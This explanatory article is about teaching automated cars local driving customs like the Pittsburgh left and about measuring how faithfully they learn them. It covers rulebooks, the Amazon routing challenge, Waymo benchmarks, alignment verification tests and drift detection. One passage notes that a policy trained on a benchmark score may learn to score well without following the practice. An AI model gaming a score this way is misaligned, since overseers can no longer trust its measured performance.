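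They propose starting from a base rulebook and refining it for each region. Three kinds of change always preserve every preference in the base rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a local custom as the lowest rule would not work for the Pittsburgh left. Waiting always delays the car, so a custom rule ranked below progress would never change what the car does. A better plan is to put the custom in the base rulebook, unranked against progress, and rank the two in each city's version.

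Data can also set some of the numbers in the rules, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle. Censi and colleagues argue that a car can safely learn these numbers from local drivers, even from malicious data, because the safety rules still take priority. This holds only if the safety rules don't depend on learned predictions. To score a turn on safety, for example, a car must predict whether the oncoming driver will yield. If it learned to predict this from bad data, it will score the turn incorrectly, even under the highest-priority rule.

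nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups.

### Do people rank driving this way?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with people's judgements. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Sixty-five annotators, each with over 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, saw pairs of drives through the same scenario and judged which was more reasonable. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

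Experts had written 14 rules and ranked most of them without seeing these data. The researchers also trained several models to predict the annotators' choices from how badly each drive broke each rule. They measured how often each method picked the drive that the annotators' combined answers favoured.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs on which over 90% agreed | Pairs split 60–40 or closer |
|---|---|---|---|
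| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Weighted sum of rule breaches | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Rulebook, plus a decision tree where it gave no ranking | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.5% |

The median annotator agreed with the combined answers 84.1% of the time, so none of the methods did as well as a typical person. The weighted sum, the rulebook and the single decision tree had overall scores too close to separate, given margins of about 3 points, even though the rulebook's ranking was written in advance and the other two were fitted to the data. The rulebook gave no answer on 118 pairs, about 7%, and was right on 78.9% of the rest.

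In one pair of drives, the first came very close to a vehicle on its right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because its rule about staying on the correct side took priority, however small the breach. In another pair, both the weighted sum and the random forest rated hitting a pedestrian as more reasonable than hitting a vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators disagreed. The rulebook can't make that mistake because avoiding pedestrians is its top rule.

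Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule when it is below a threshold learned from data. This would also help with the Pittsburgh left. If delays of up to 3 seconds count as zero, letting one car turn first scores the same on progress as going immediately, so a rule for local custom at the bottom of the list can decide between them. Letting two cars turn takes 6 seconds, so it still scores worse on progress.

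The comparisons also exposed a missing rule about giving way to pedestrians on a crosswalk. Ranking rules can't make up for a practice that nobody wrote down. The study provides little evidence about local practice because its scenarios had no traffic lights or stop signs, the other road users never reacted to the car, and the annotators were not chosen for their knowledge of a particular city.

### Notes on a map

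Some practices are specific to a single junction, and a map can store them as an extra layer on top of the lanes and signs. Mobileye, which supplies camera systems to carmakers, builds such layers from data that cars send back. The layers record where drivers actually stop, where they creep forward for a better view and how fast they usually drive. For instance, at a junction where a hedge hides the cross traffic, most drivers may stop a second time two metres past the painted line.

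A note for a Pittsburgh junction might record that the first oncoming driver let a waiting car turn first on 60 of the 75 occasions (80%) when the light turned green, and set off about 3 seconds later. An automated car in the oncoming lane could use this to decide how long to wait. The note would not justify an automated car turning first, because that requires about 97% confidence that the particular driver opposite will yield.

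Because the map stores a separate record for each junction, nobody has to decide which cities have the custom. Facts about individual roads can matter a good deal. In Google's route study, they accounted for roughly half of the improvement over hand-tuned costs. But a quiet junction may have only three observations, and if the owner trims the hedge and drivers start behaving differently, the map will be wrong until enough cars have passed to correct it. Averaging also hides any split between drivers who wait and drivers who go at once.

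### Turning examples into a written rule

Language models make it possible to store a practice as ordinary text. The clearest test comes from household robots. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, built a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them where its owner wants them. It works as follows:

1. The owner gives a few examples: a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet.
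2. A language model summarises them as a rule: light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet.
3. Software takes the categories from the rule and gives them to an image classifier as the labels to choose from.
4. The robot photographs each object, classifies it and applies the rule.

The researchers tested the rules on 96 written scenarios, each with new objects to put away.

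| What the language model used | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The examples, without writing a rule | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own written rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Writing the rule down improved the results even though it added no information. It also helped the robot recognise objects. The classifier recognised 95.5% of objects when choosing among the rule's categories, but only 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scenario.

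The real robot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. Its rule gave the right place for every object the robot located. The failures came from not finding, misidentifying or fumbling objects.

The language model was a version of GPT-3, and current models would probably write better summaries. Older models in the study tended to list the example objects instead of generalising. Even a better model can't fully remove the ambiguity in a few examples. Black socks would go in the closet under the rule above, but an owner who keeps all socks in the drawer would have given the same four examples. Because the rule is in plain English, the owner can spot the mistake and correct it.

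Engineers could write a rule for Pittsburgh, such as "When the light turns green, let the first oncoming car turn left if it is waiting to." It would be just as easy to read and edit, and they could delete it for other cities. But it leaves out how long to wait and what to do if the other driver hesitates. People can easily say where clothes go when asked, but much of the skill of driving through a junction is hard to put into words. Text is therefore better suited to recording that a custom exists than to controlling the car's movements second by second.

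### Constraints inferred from behaviour

Engineers can also infer what people treat as off limits by noticing when people pass up a better option. If drivers could set off the moment the light turns green but regularly wait while an oncoming car is signalling left, they may be following a constraint against setting off early.

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for such statements, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The Pittsburgh custom might become:

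always [(fresh green and first opposing car signalling left) → (stay stopped until (that car has cleared the junction or T seconds have passed))].

A person can read this, and a program can check any recorded or planned trajectory against it. Software can estimate T from demonstrations. If 90% of the drivers who yielded set off again within 4 seconds, T = 4 would be a reasonable choice. Setting T to 0 switches the custom off.

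The recordings will also satisfy many formulas that no driver follows. Suppose that in 60 recordings with a bus waiting opposite, nobody turned first. Drivers may avoid turning in front of buses, or this may be chance. Even if 5% of drivers turn first in this situation, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 60 recordings will show it. Software that tests hundreds of candidate formulas will find many such coincidences.

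Exceptions cause the opposite problem. If 20% of drivers don't yield, a formula that begins with "always" is false in one recording out of five. Engineers can replace the strict constraint with a penalty that the machine tries to keep low, as the winners of a large public competition on drivers' tacit knowledge did.

### The Amazon routing challenge

Amazon gives its delivery drivers a computed route, but they often depart from it because they know where to park, which roads are awkward and which stops go well together. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a contest to capture this knowledge. The data, described in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), consist of 6,112 training routes that drivers had followed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, and another 3,072 for the final evaluation. Entrants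 received the stops on each evaluation route and had to predict the order in which an experienced driver had visited them.

The score measured how far the predicted order differed from the real one, with 0 for a perfect match. On a set of 1,107 good training routes, random orders scored about 0.92. The quickest possible tours scored 0.0703, so ordinary route optimisation already came fairly close. But the drivers' tours took 12.9% more travel time than the quickest ones, which suggested that the drivers were respecting limits the optimiser didn't have.

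In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), the optimisation specialists Cook, Held and Helsgaun looked for the limits that drivers observed in their routes. They compared maps of the drivers' tours with the quickest tours and turned each difference into a constraint. Their method won the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge.

The most obvious difference was that drivers usually finished one *zone* before starting the next, while the quickest tour left zones and returned to them later. Zones are the small areas into which Amazon divides its delivery territory. A typical route has about 20 of them, with seven stops in each.

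The order of the zones mattered even more. When Cook and colleagues gave their program the order each driver had used, the score fell to about 0.005. For a new route they had to guess the order, and they found two sources of clues.

One way to encode drivers' practice is to build constraints from zone codes, which look like "A-2.1D". On one route the driver visited zones 1D, 2D and 3D, then 3C, 2C and 1C, then 1B and 2B, going back and forth like someone mowing a lawn. One team's software grouped zones whose codes shared certain symbols and added constraints that favoured this back-and-forth order.

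The software also used past routes. For each new route, it found the training route from the same depot with the most zones in common, giving extra weight to routes Amazon had rated highly. If the earlier driver had finished zone a before zone b, the new route should do the same. If the driver had gone back and forth between the two, the software inferred no order.

| Constraints on the quickest tour | Score |
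|---|---|
| None | 0.0703 |
| Finish each zone before the next | 0.0485 |
| Also follow the patterns in the zone codes | 0.0278 |
| Also follow the zone order of a similar past route | 0.0205 |
| Also copy some moves between groups of zones from a past route | 0.0199 |

To find a good tour, the program starts from a random one and repeatedly swaps three or four of its links. It keeps a change only if the tour gets shorter and the total penalty for broken constraints doesn't rise. The team set each penalty to either 1 or 1,000, depending on the type of constraint, and didn't tune these values to the data.

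The submitted version scored 0.0248 on the evaluation routes, and the next two teams scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. The rules allowed 12 hours of computing to learn from the training routes, enough to train a large neural network, and the winners used 109 seconds.

### What the other teams learned

*Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (Guo, Mo and Wang, 2023) describes several attempts at machine learning by the team that came second. The team used neural networks to predict the first zone, the stops one at a time, or the whole sequence, and also tried reinforcement learning. With only about 6,000 routes to learn from, none of these methods beat a conventional optimiser.

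They instead submitted a program that weighted travel times. It multiplied the time between two zones by 3.8 if the zones belonged to different major areas, and by 2.5 if they were in the same area but their codes weren't adjacent. The team found these multipliers by trying many combinations on the training routes. The program also reversed some finished routes, because drivers tended to serve businesses and deliver bulky packages early. The team later returned to neural networks, and *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) describes one that reads the whole list of stops and also compares them in pairs.

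The third-placed entry used penalties set by hand. *A Contextual Framework for Learning Routing Experiences in Last-mile Delivery* (Sun and Arslan, 2024) later compared that approach with learning from data. The paper's simplest learned method counted how often drivers moved from one zone to another and gave frequent moves low penalties.

| Method | Score on training routes | Score on held-out routes |
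|---|---|---|
| Multipliers set by hand | 0.0362 | 0.0386 |
| Learned from counts | 0.0374 | 0.0575 |
| Learned where the data contain the move, by hand elsewhere | 0.0108 | 0.0299 |

The counts alone did badly on new routes because they gave no guidance on moves that no driver in the training data had made. Filling those gaps with the hand-set rule improved on the rule's own score by 22.5%. For local driving, a car could similarly rely on recorded behaviour at junctions where it has plenty of data and follow a general rule at the others.

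A simple learned model could also be competitive with little data. In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a model in under 4 seconds to predict the next zone code from the preceding ones. A conventional optimiser then ordered the stops within each zone. The method scored 0.0374, between the scores of the second- and third-placed teams.

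Ghosh, Kuiper and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Global and Optimize Local*, combined past moves between zones with travel times in a single score. They found that past behaviour was most useful for choosing where to start, and that near the end of a route it was best to consider only the time needed to return to the depot.

### Whose practice did the winners recover?

Amazon's software proposed a route and the driver adjusted it, as Cook, Held and Helsgaun explain in *Just Passing Through*. The broad shape of a tour therefore probably came from the software, and the smaller changes from the driver's own knowledge. Amazon didn't release the proposed routes, so the winners could not tell how much of what they had recovered came from the drivers and how much from the software.

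The scores suggest that the planning software influenced the order in which drivers visited zones. Constraints based only on Amazon's zones and their codes, without the zone order of any particular past route, lowered the score from 0.0703 to 0.0278, which is 84% of the improvement the winners achieved with all their constraints. Drivers have no obvious reason to visit zones in the order of their codes unless the proposed route or the way the warehouse loaded the van encourages it.

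Wu and colleagues noticed that the same zone code can refer to places in different cities, so they tried training separate models for different locations. This made little difference, which is further evidence that the patterns did not come mainly from drivers' knowledge of their own streets, since separate models should have captured that knowledge better. However, splitting the data also left each model with fewer examples, which may have offset any improvement.

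Parking and awkward roads affect the order of individual stops. The training routes rarely included the same stop or street twice, so Cook and colleagues could extract few constraints on that order. The contest was meant to capture drivers' tacit knowledge, but its data were much better suited to showing how Amazon organises deliveries.

This problem was easier to notice because the constraints were readable. Anyone can see that they refer to zone codes and can ask who chose the codes. A neural network with the same score might have relied on the same patterns without anyone realising. Readers can also see that many of the constraints would stop working if Amazon changed its coding scheme, even though the drivers would know their streets as well as before.

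Amazon could settle the question by comparing each proposed route with the one the driver followed. Drivers' changes would be better training data for tacit knowledge than the finished routes, much as a supervisor's takeovers are more informative than hours of uneventful driving.

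## Checking that the practice was learned faithfully

*Fidelity* is how closely a machine's behaviour matches the practice it was meant to learn. Checking it means testing whether the machine does what local people do, whether it does so only when they would, and whether it responds to cues that will still be right in new cases. In Pittsburgh, a faithful car lets the first oncoming driver turn left when the light turns green, and sets off promptly when nobody is waiting to turn. It bases that choice on whether a car is waiting, not on something that happened to accompany waiting cars in the recordings.

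### Why average accuracy misleads

Ranking cars by accuracy can favour one that never learned a local custom over one that learned it imperfectly. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 recorded moments, and in 100 of them local drivers hold back to let someone turn. A car that ignores the custom but matches the drivers everywhere else scores 99%. A second car holds back in 90 of those 100 moments, but also in 200 moments when the drivers didn't, so it scores 97.9%.

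Two separate rates make the cars easier to compare. The second car reproduces 90% of the drivers' waits, but a local driver would have made only 90 of its 290 waits (31%). The first car reproduces none of the drivers' waits. To calculate these rates, engineers must first label the moments when the custom applies, usually by asking local drivers.

### Comparing plans with recordings

Developers often measure *displacement error*, the distance between where the machine planned to be and where the human driver went. The average displacement error covers the whole plan, and the final displacement error covers only its last moment. Neither accounts for the direction of the error. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that two plans can deviate by similar amounts even when one is a safe alternative and the other risks a serious collision.

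Comparing a machine with a single recording also penalises it for reproducing the variety in human driving. If 80% of drivers wait when the light turns green, a car that always waits matches 80% of the recordings, while a car that waits at random 80% of the time matches only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), even though it waits exactly as often as human drivers do.

*Likelihood* corrects this by measuring how much probability the policy gave to what the driver did. If drivers wait 80% of the time, a policy that gives waiting a probability of 80% has an average log-likelihood of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A policy that gives waiting a probability of 99% scores about −0.93, which is worse. But a policy that relies on a false cue can still score well, because the cue is present in the test recordings too.

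### Letting the machine drive

All these comparisons are *open-loop tests*, in which the machine's outputs don't affect what it observes next. In a *closed-loop test*, the machine drives, usually in a simulator, and has to deal with the results of its actions. Only a closed-loop test can show small errors growing, or a car that stops and never sets off again.

Displacement error is a poor guide to closed-loop performance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. The system with the smallest displacement error had the second-worst driving score, 38 out of 100. The system with the best score, 66, had only the fourth-smallest error. The researchers report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving, but the figures in their table give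 a weaker −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

The NAVSIM benchmark predicts closed-loop scores better. It gives a plan zero for causing a collision or leaving the road, and otherwise scores its progress, comfort and time to collision. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90. The system with the best safety scores came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where the simulator penalised slow driving. Progress alone predicted the closed-loop score much better than collision avoidance did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45.

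Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo study in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures among models of one design, but not between designs. Even for a single model, the two kinds of test can give conflicting results. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, studied a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Removing the reasoning reduced the open-loop error by 3.3%. But in closed loop, the number of scenes the car passed fell from 252 to 243 out of 300, and the number of collisions it caused rose from 13 to 21. The drop in passes could be chance, but the closed-loop results show no sign of the improvement that the open-loop result suggested.

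Some newer benchmarks fall between the two. The second version of NAVSIM adds camera views rendered in advance from positions near the human driver's path. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that the model still never sees a view that its own plan produced.

Closed-loop tests depend on realistic simulated road users. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), Montali, Lambert and colleagues explain that drivers replayed from recordings seem too aggressive because they never change course, while drivers that follow simple hand-written rules are too accommodating. At the Pittsburgh junction, a replayed driver who turned left in the recording will turn again even if the automated car has already started moving, and the simulator will record a crash that a real driver would have avoided. A rule-based driver might always give way, so an automated car could turn first every time and appear to have learned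 the custom. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in which other road users react.

### Scoring the realism of simulated traffic

Waymo's challenge is widely used to measure whether simulated road users behave like real ones. An entry receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and produces 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds, controlling up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. For each of nine measurements, software builds a histogram of the simulated values and reads off the probability of the recorded value.

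| Group | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, angular speed, angular acceleration |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest object, time to collision, collisions |
| Map | Distance to the road edge, leaving the road |

The *realism score*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of these likelihoods in which collisions and leaving the road count double. The 2025 version also includes traffic-light violations, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026).

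In 2023, road users that kept a constant velocity scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recorded traffic scored only 0.722, because the scoring method treats the moments in a clip as independent samples. It does this so that entries don't have to reproduce each action at exactly the right time.

That leniency is a problem for customs that depend on timing. One driver might pause for 3 seconds when the light turns green, while another sets off at once and pauses for 3 seconds further down the road. Both could get similar speed scores, although only the first let anyone turn.

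Scores from different years aren't comparable. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that a constant-velocity model scores about 0.40 on the 2025 version. Scores also fall within a fairly narrow range. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained by self-play without any guidance towards human driving scored 0.68. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks. Because the range is narrow, the gap of about 0.04 that Wang and colleagues found between NOMAD and replayed human driving is larger than it looks.

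None of the nine measurements records who went first. If missing a custom lowers a scene's score by 0.1, and the custom matters in 1% of scenes, the overall score falls by only 0.001. Engineers checking a particular custom should calculate a separate score for the scenes where it applies.

### Plans scored by people

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset provides several plans scored by people instead of a single correct recording. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For a critical moment in a clip, a model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths. Software narrows them to about a dozen, and trained raters choose three, including at least one good one.

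Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when a path has several faults.

The *rater feedback score* of a new plan depends on how close it comes to these three paths:

1. Compare the plan with each path at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds. The tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. These tolerances shrink at low speeds, to half for a car that starts from rest.
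2. Divide each error by its tolerance and let d be the larger of the two results. If d is at most 1, the plan earns the path's full score s. Otherwise it earns s × 0.1^(d − 1).
3. Take the best result among the three paths at each time, and average the two times.
4. Raise any result below 4 to 4. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the exception: the floor doesn't apply to a plan that stays within tolerance of one path at both times, so copying a path rated 2 can still earn a 2.

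Suppose raters score three paths for the oncoming car at a Pittsburgh junction, giving 10 points for setting off at once, 8 for waiting 3 seconds and 6 for not moving at all. Cars accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A new plan waits 1.5 seconds, which may be long enough if the other driver turns promptly. It is 2.25 metres ahead of the 3-second path at the first check, where the tolerance is 2 metres, and 8.25 metres ahead at the second, where the tolerance is 3.6 metres. It therefore earns 8 × 0.1^0.125 = 6.0 and 8 × 0.1^1.29 = 0.4. The average is 3.2, so the plan gets the minimum score of 4. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a car that turned right when every rated path turned left also got 4.

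The rubric leaves little room for local custom. Raters could deduct points for inefficiency from the car that waits, and they would have to deduct 2 points from a car that made the Pittsburgh left, because that turn is illegal. The dataset also doesn't name the cities, so outside researchers can't check whether drivers or raters differ from city to city.

Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the rater feedback score and displacement error among 19 contest entries. One entry had among the smallest displacement errors but a much lower rater score than most others, while another had a large error and a rater score near the top. As evidence that the rater score tracks quality, they show that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model more relevant training, more cameras and more attempts at each plan. This check is reasonable, but it doesn't compare the score with anyone's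 independent judgement.

Models now seem to score about as well as the human drivers they learned from. Seo and Joa reported the best published result on the hidden test set, 8.135, in October 2026. The previous best was 8.079. *SWIFT* (November 2026) reports 8.005, and the winner of the 2025 contest, described in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), scored 7.99. The human drivers' recorded paths score 8.13 on the validation set, which contains different clips from the test set.

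That doesn't make them equally good drivers. Sun and colleagues showed annotators a model's plan beside the human driver's path in 151 of the validation scenes and asked whether the plan added any danger. Plans from their own reconstruction of Poutine did so in 65% of scenes, and plans from RAP, another leading model, did so in 51%, although Poutine had the smaller displacement error. Even among the plans with the highest rater scores, 40% added danger. These figures are far higher than any likely crash rate, because annotators were told to flag every plausible risk and the 32 categories of threat include poor-quality driving. The categories come from California's driver handbook, so this test, too, could count a local custom as a fault.

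Both of Waymo's scores are also used for training. Rowe and colleagues used the rater feedback score as the reward for Poutine, and *RLFTSim* (2026) trains simulated traffic directly on the realism score. Once a policy has trained on a score, that score is weaker evidence of fidelity, because the policy may have learned to score well without following the practice faithfully. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats all open-loop scores, including the rater feedback score, as auxiliary indicators of driving quality.

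### Testing the reasons

A car can match local behaviour in every recorded case and still have learned the wrong reason for it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose testing a machine's priorities with a few questions, chosen so that a machine that answers all of them correctly must have the same priorities as the tester.

Their method assumes that the machine's reward is a weighted sum of features, w·f. Each question offers two trajectories, A and B, of which the tester prefers A. A machine that also prefers A must have weights that satisfy

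w·(f(A) − f(B)) > 0.

Every question therefore rules out some weights. Many questions rule out nothing new, and software can find and remove them.

Suppose local drivers will accept a detour of 2 extra minutes to avoid a difficult left turn, but not one of 3 minutes. Testing a machine on these two detours shows whether its limit is also between 2 and 3 minutes. Detours of 1 or 5 minutes don't need testing, because those results follow from the first two.

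In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues collected 100 preferences from a program standing in for a person. One six-question test built from these preferences distinguished aligned machines from misaligned ones without error. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%.

The guarantee depends on the machine choosing consistently, as if to maximise a reward built from the same features the tester uses, which a cloned policy may not do. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification of a machine is impossible if testers can observe only its actions, since it might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. The features also limit what testers can check. If no feature represents whether the other driver expects to go first, no test question can reveal whether the machine has learned the Pittsburgh left.

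*Paired scenarios* test the reasons without needing a reward function. Engineers run the policy twice in the same simulated scene and change only one cue. For an oncoming car that should yield on a fresh green, the pairs might be:

| Change to the scene | What local drivers do | What a car that fails may have learned |
|---|---|---|
| The opposing car goes straight on instead of signalling left | Set off at once | To start slowly at every green light |
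| The light has been green for 20 seconds | Keep driving | To yield to anyone waiting to turn |
| A second opposing car also waits to turn | Let only the first one go | To wait until the queue clears |
| The opposing car's headlights are off | Wait as before | To use headlights as the cue |
| The junction is in a city without the custom | Set off at once | That every city has the custom |

The headlights test looks for causal confusion, which can go unnoticed in ordinary test recordings. Suppose a car waits in 80 of 100 scenes where the opposing driver signals left, and in 76 of the same scenes with the signal removed. Its 80% yielding rate looks good, but the signal barely affects whether the car waits.

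Changing one cue can make a scene inconsistent. If engineers switch off a turn signal but leave the car angled to the left with its wheels turned, a good driver may still wait. Engineers should therefore have local drivers respond to the edited scenes too, and compare the policy with the drivers' answers instead of their own expectations.

### Asking local experts

Experienced locals can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Engineers can test this blind by rendering human and machine drives in the same style, mixing them, and asking locals which ones look like a local's driving. Judges reject some real human behaviour too, as they did in the walking study by Kretzschmar and colleagues, so the benchmark for the machine is the rate at which they accept the human drives.

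Judgments of a vehicle's behavior also depend on the judge's point of view. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) surveyed 116 people about an automated golf cart in places such as shopping malls. When the cart got stuck behind a pedestrian, people who imagined being the pedestrian mostly chose to step aside to the right, while those who imagined being passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay behind. At a junction, experts should judge the same encounter from the points of view of the turning driver, someone inside the automated car and someone in the queue behind it.

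Engineers also need to know how far the experts agree with one another. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two judges each label 90% of clips "local" and agree on 85% of them. If both had labelled clips at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experienced drivers' agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If experienced drivers agree this little, the question may be unclear, or the city may not have a single custom for the machine to learn.

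In the study by Sun and colleagues, three researchers who labelled the same plans for danger reached a kappa of 0.71. Annotators from outside the project were less consistent, partly because they found it hard to imagine the motion from a path drawn on an image. Local taxi drivers would probably have the same difficulty, so they should see video instead. The drivers may also agree less about custom than the researchers did about danger.

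### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose local drivers yield on 80% of fresh greens and the automated car yields on only 70%. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the *power* of the test) and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist (its *significance level*). The number of encounters they need in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

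The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 encounters per group. If testers already know the local rate precisely from earlier recordings, they need only about 137 encounters with the car to detect a drop from 80% to 70%.

If a relevant encounter occurs once every 10 hours, recording 290 of them takes 2,900 hours of ordinary driving. The formula assumes that encounters are independent. Recording the same 10 commuters 29 times each gives much less information than recording 290 different drivers.

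A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the car learned the practice faithfully. If both groups yield exactly 80% of the time in 290 encounters each, the true rates could still differ by about 6.5 percentage points. Testers should decide beforehand how large a gap they can accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

### When the custom changes

Local practice can change after the tests, and automated cars may help change it. If a city's automated cars always let the first driver turn, people may stop waiting for a sign before they go, and a second driver may start to follow the first. The old policy would still score well on a benchmark recorded before the change, so evidence of the change has to come from current traffic.

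A deployed car can collect this evidence by recording what it predicted in each encounter and what happened. Suppose its model gives oncoming drivers an 80% chance of yielding, and engineers want to know if the rate falls to 70%. They can keep a running total S, which starts at zero and never drops below it. After each encounter, they add the logarithm of

(probability of the outcome at 70%) / (probability of the outcome at 80%).

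Each driver who yields changes S by ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13, and each driver who doesn't changes it by ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. S tends to stay near zero while the old rate holds, and drifts upwards if the rate falls. If engineers set the alarm at S = 4, it will sound on average about 110 encounters after the rate falls to 70%, and false alarms will come once in roughly 2,000 encounters or more. A single car might need 1,100 hours to meet 110 drivers, but a fleet of 100 cars would need 11 hours each. Engineers can use a second total to detect a rise in the same way.

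An alarm shows that the predictions no longer fit the data, but not why. The cause might be roadworks, a dirty camera or an influx of new residents. Engineers can narrow it down by looking at encounters between human drivers that the cars record. If people still yield to one another but no longer to automated cars, they have kept the old custom and developed a different one for machines. The car would then need one model to predict how people treat each other and another to predict how they treat it.

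As automated cars become more common, more of the drivers recorded in recent traffic will be machines, some of them running earlier versions of the policy being retrained. A car that learns from them may reproduce its own past mistakes as if they were local practice. Developers can reduce this risk by labelling automated vehicles in the recordings and learning the custom only from human drivers, although those drivers may by then have adapted to the automated cars.

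## Local practices a machine should not copy

A car can match local drivers perfectly and still do something it shouldn't, such as rolling through stop signs because everyone else does. The case for following local practice anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. Road users act on what they expect others to do.
2. A vehicle that breaks those expectations causes confusion and collisions.
3. A vehicle should therefore follow local practice, even against the letter of the law.

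### How well the argument holds up

There is good evidence that expectations follow practice more closely than law. In Oregon every intersection is legally a crosswalk, marked or not. For *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) had pedestrians wait at the kerb of one Portland intersection before and after the city added stripes and signs. A driver stopped for them in 60 of 319 attempts (19%) before the change and 396 of 409 (97%) after it, although the crossing's legal status stayed the same.

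Often, though, people expect others to obey the law. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving. Several valued obeying traffic rules partly because the public expects it. Where people do expect this, conforming to their expectations means following the rules.

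The evidence that unexpected behaviour causes confusion is mostly anecdotal. Fortune (2023) quoted a post about six driverless Cruise cars that sat at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes while traffic came to a standstill. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) described Waymo cars freezing at minor obstacles and causing traffic jams. But a car that blocks an intersection isn't obeying the law, so these incidents don't show that following the rules caused the problem.

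There is less evidence that failing to drive like locals causes collisions. Dong and colleagues write that socially compliant driving "is expected to" improve safety, which is a prediction, not a measurement. Waymo's record suggests the opposite, since its cars deferred to everyone and had few serious crashes. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes them as having been the most polite drivers on the road for years. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK Government consultation document, reports that Waymo's research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The cars might have had even fewer if they had driven more like locals, and the figures would not include a crash between two human drivers whom a Waymo had confused.

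Even if unexpected behaviour causes collisions, it doesn't follow that a car should copy local practice, because it can allow for a practice without taking part in it. Carnegie Mellon's cars, for example, could let other drivers make a Pittsburgh left without ever making one themselves. One of the specialists similarly said that a car that understands how people bend the rules can respond to them more safely.

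### What the argument leaves out

The argument covers only the people who share an expectation. Two drivers may understand each other while a pedestrian from out of town has no idea what they are about to do. A practice can also be unlawful or treat some people worse than others.

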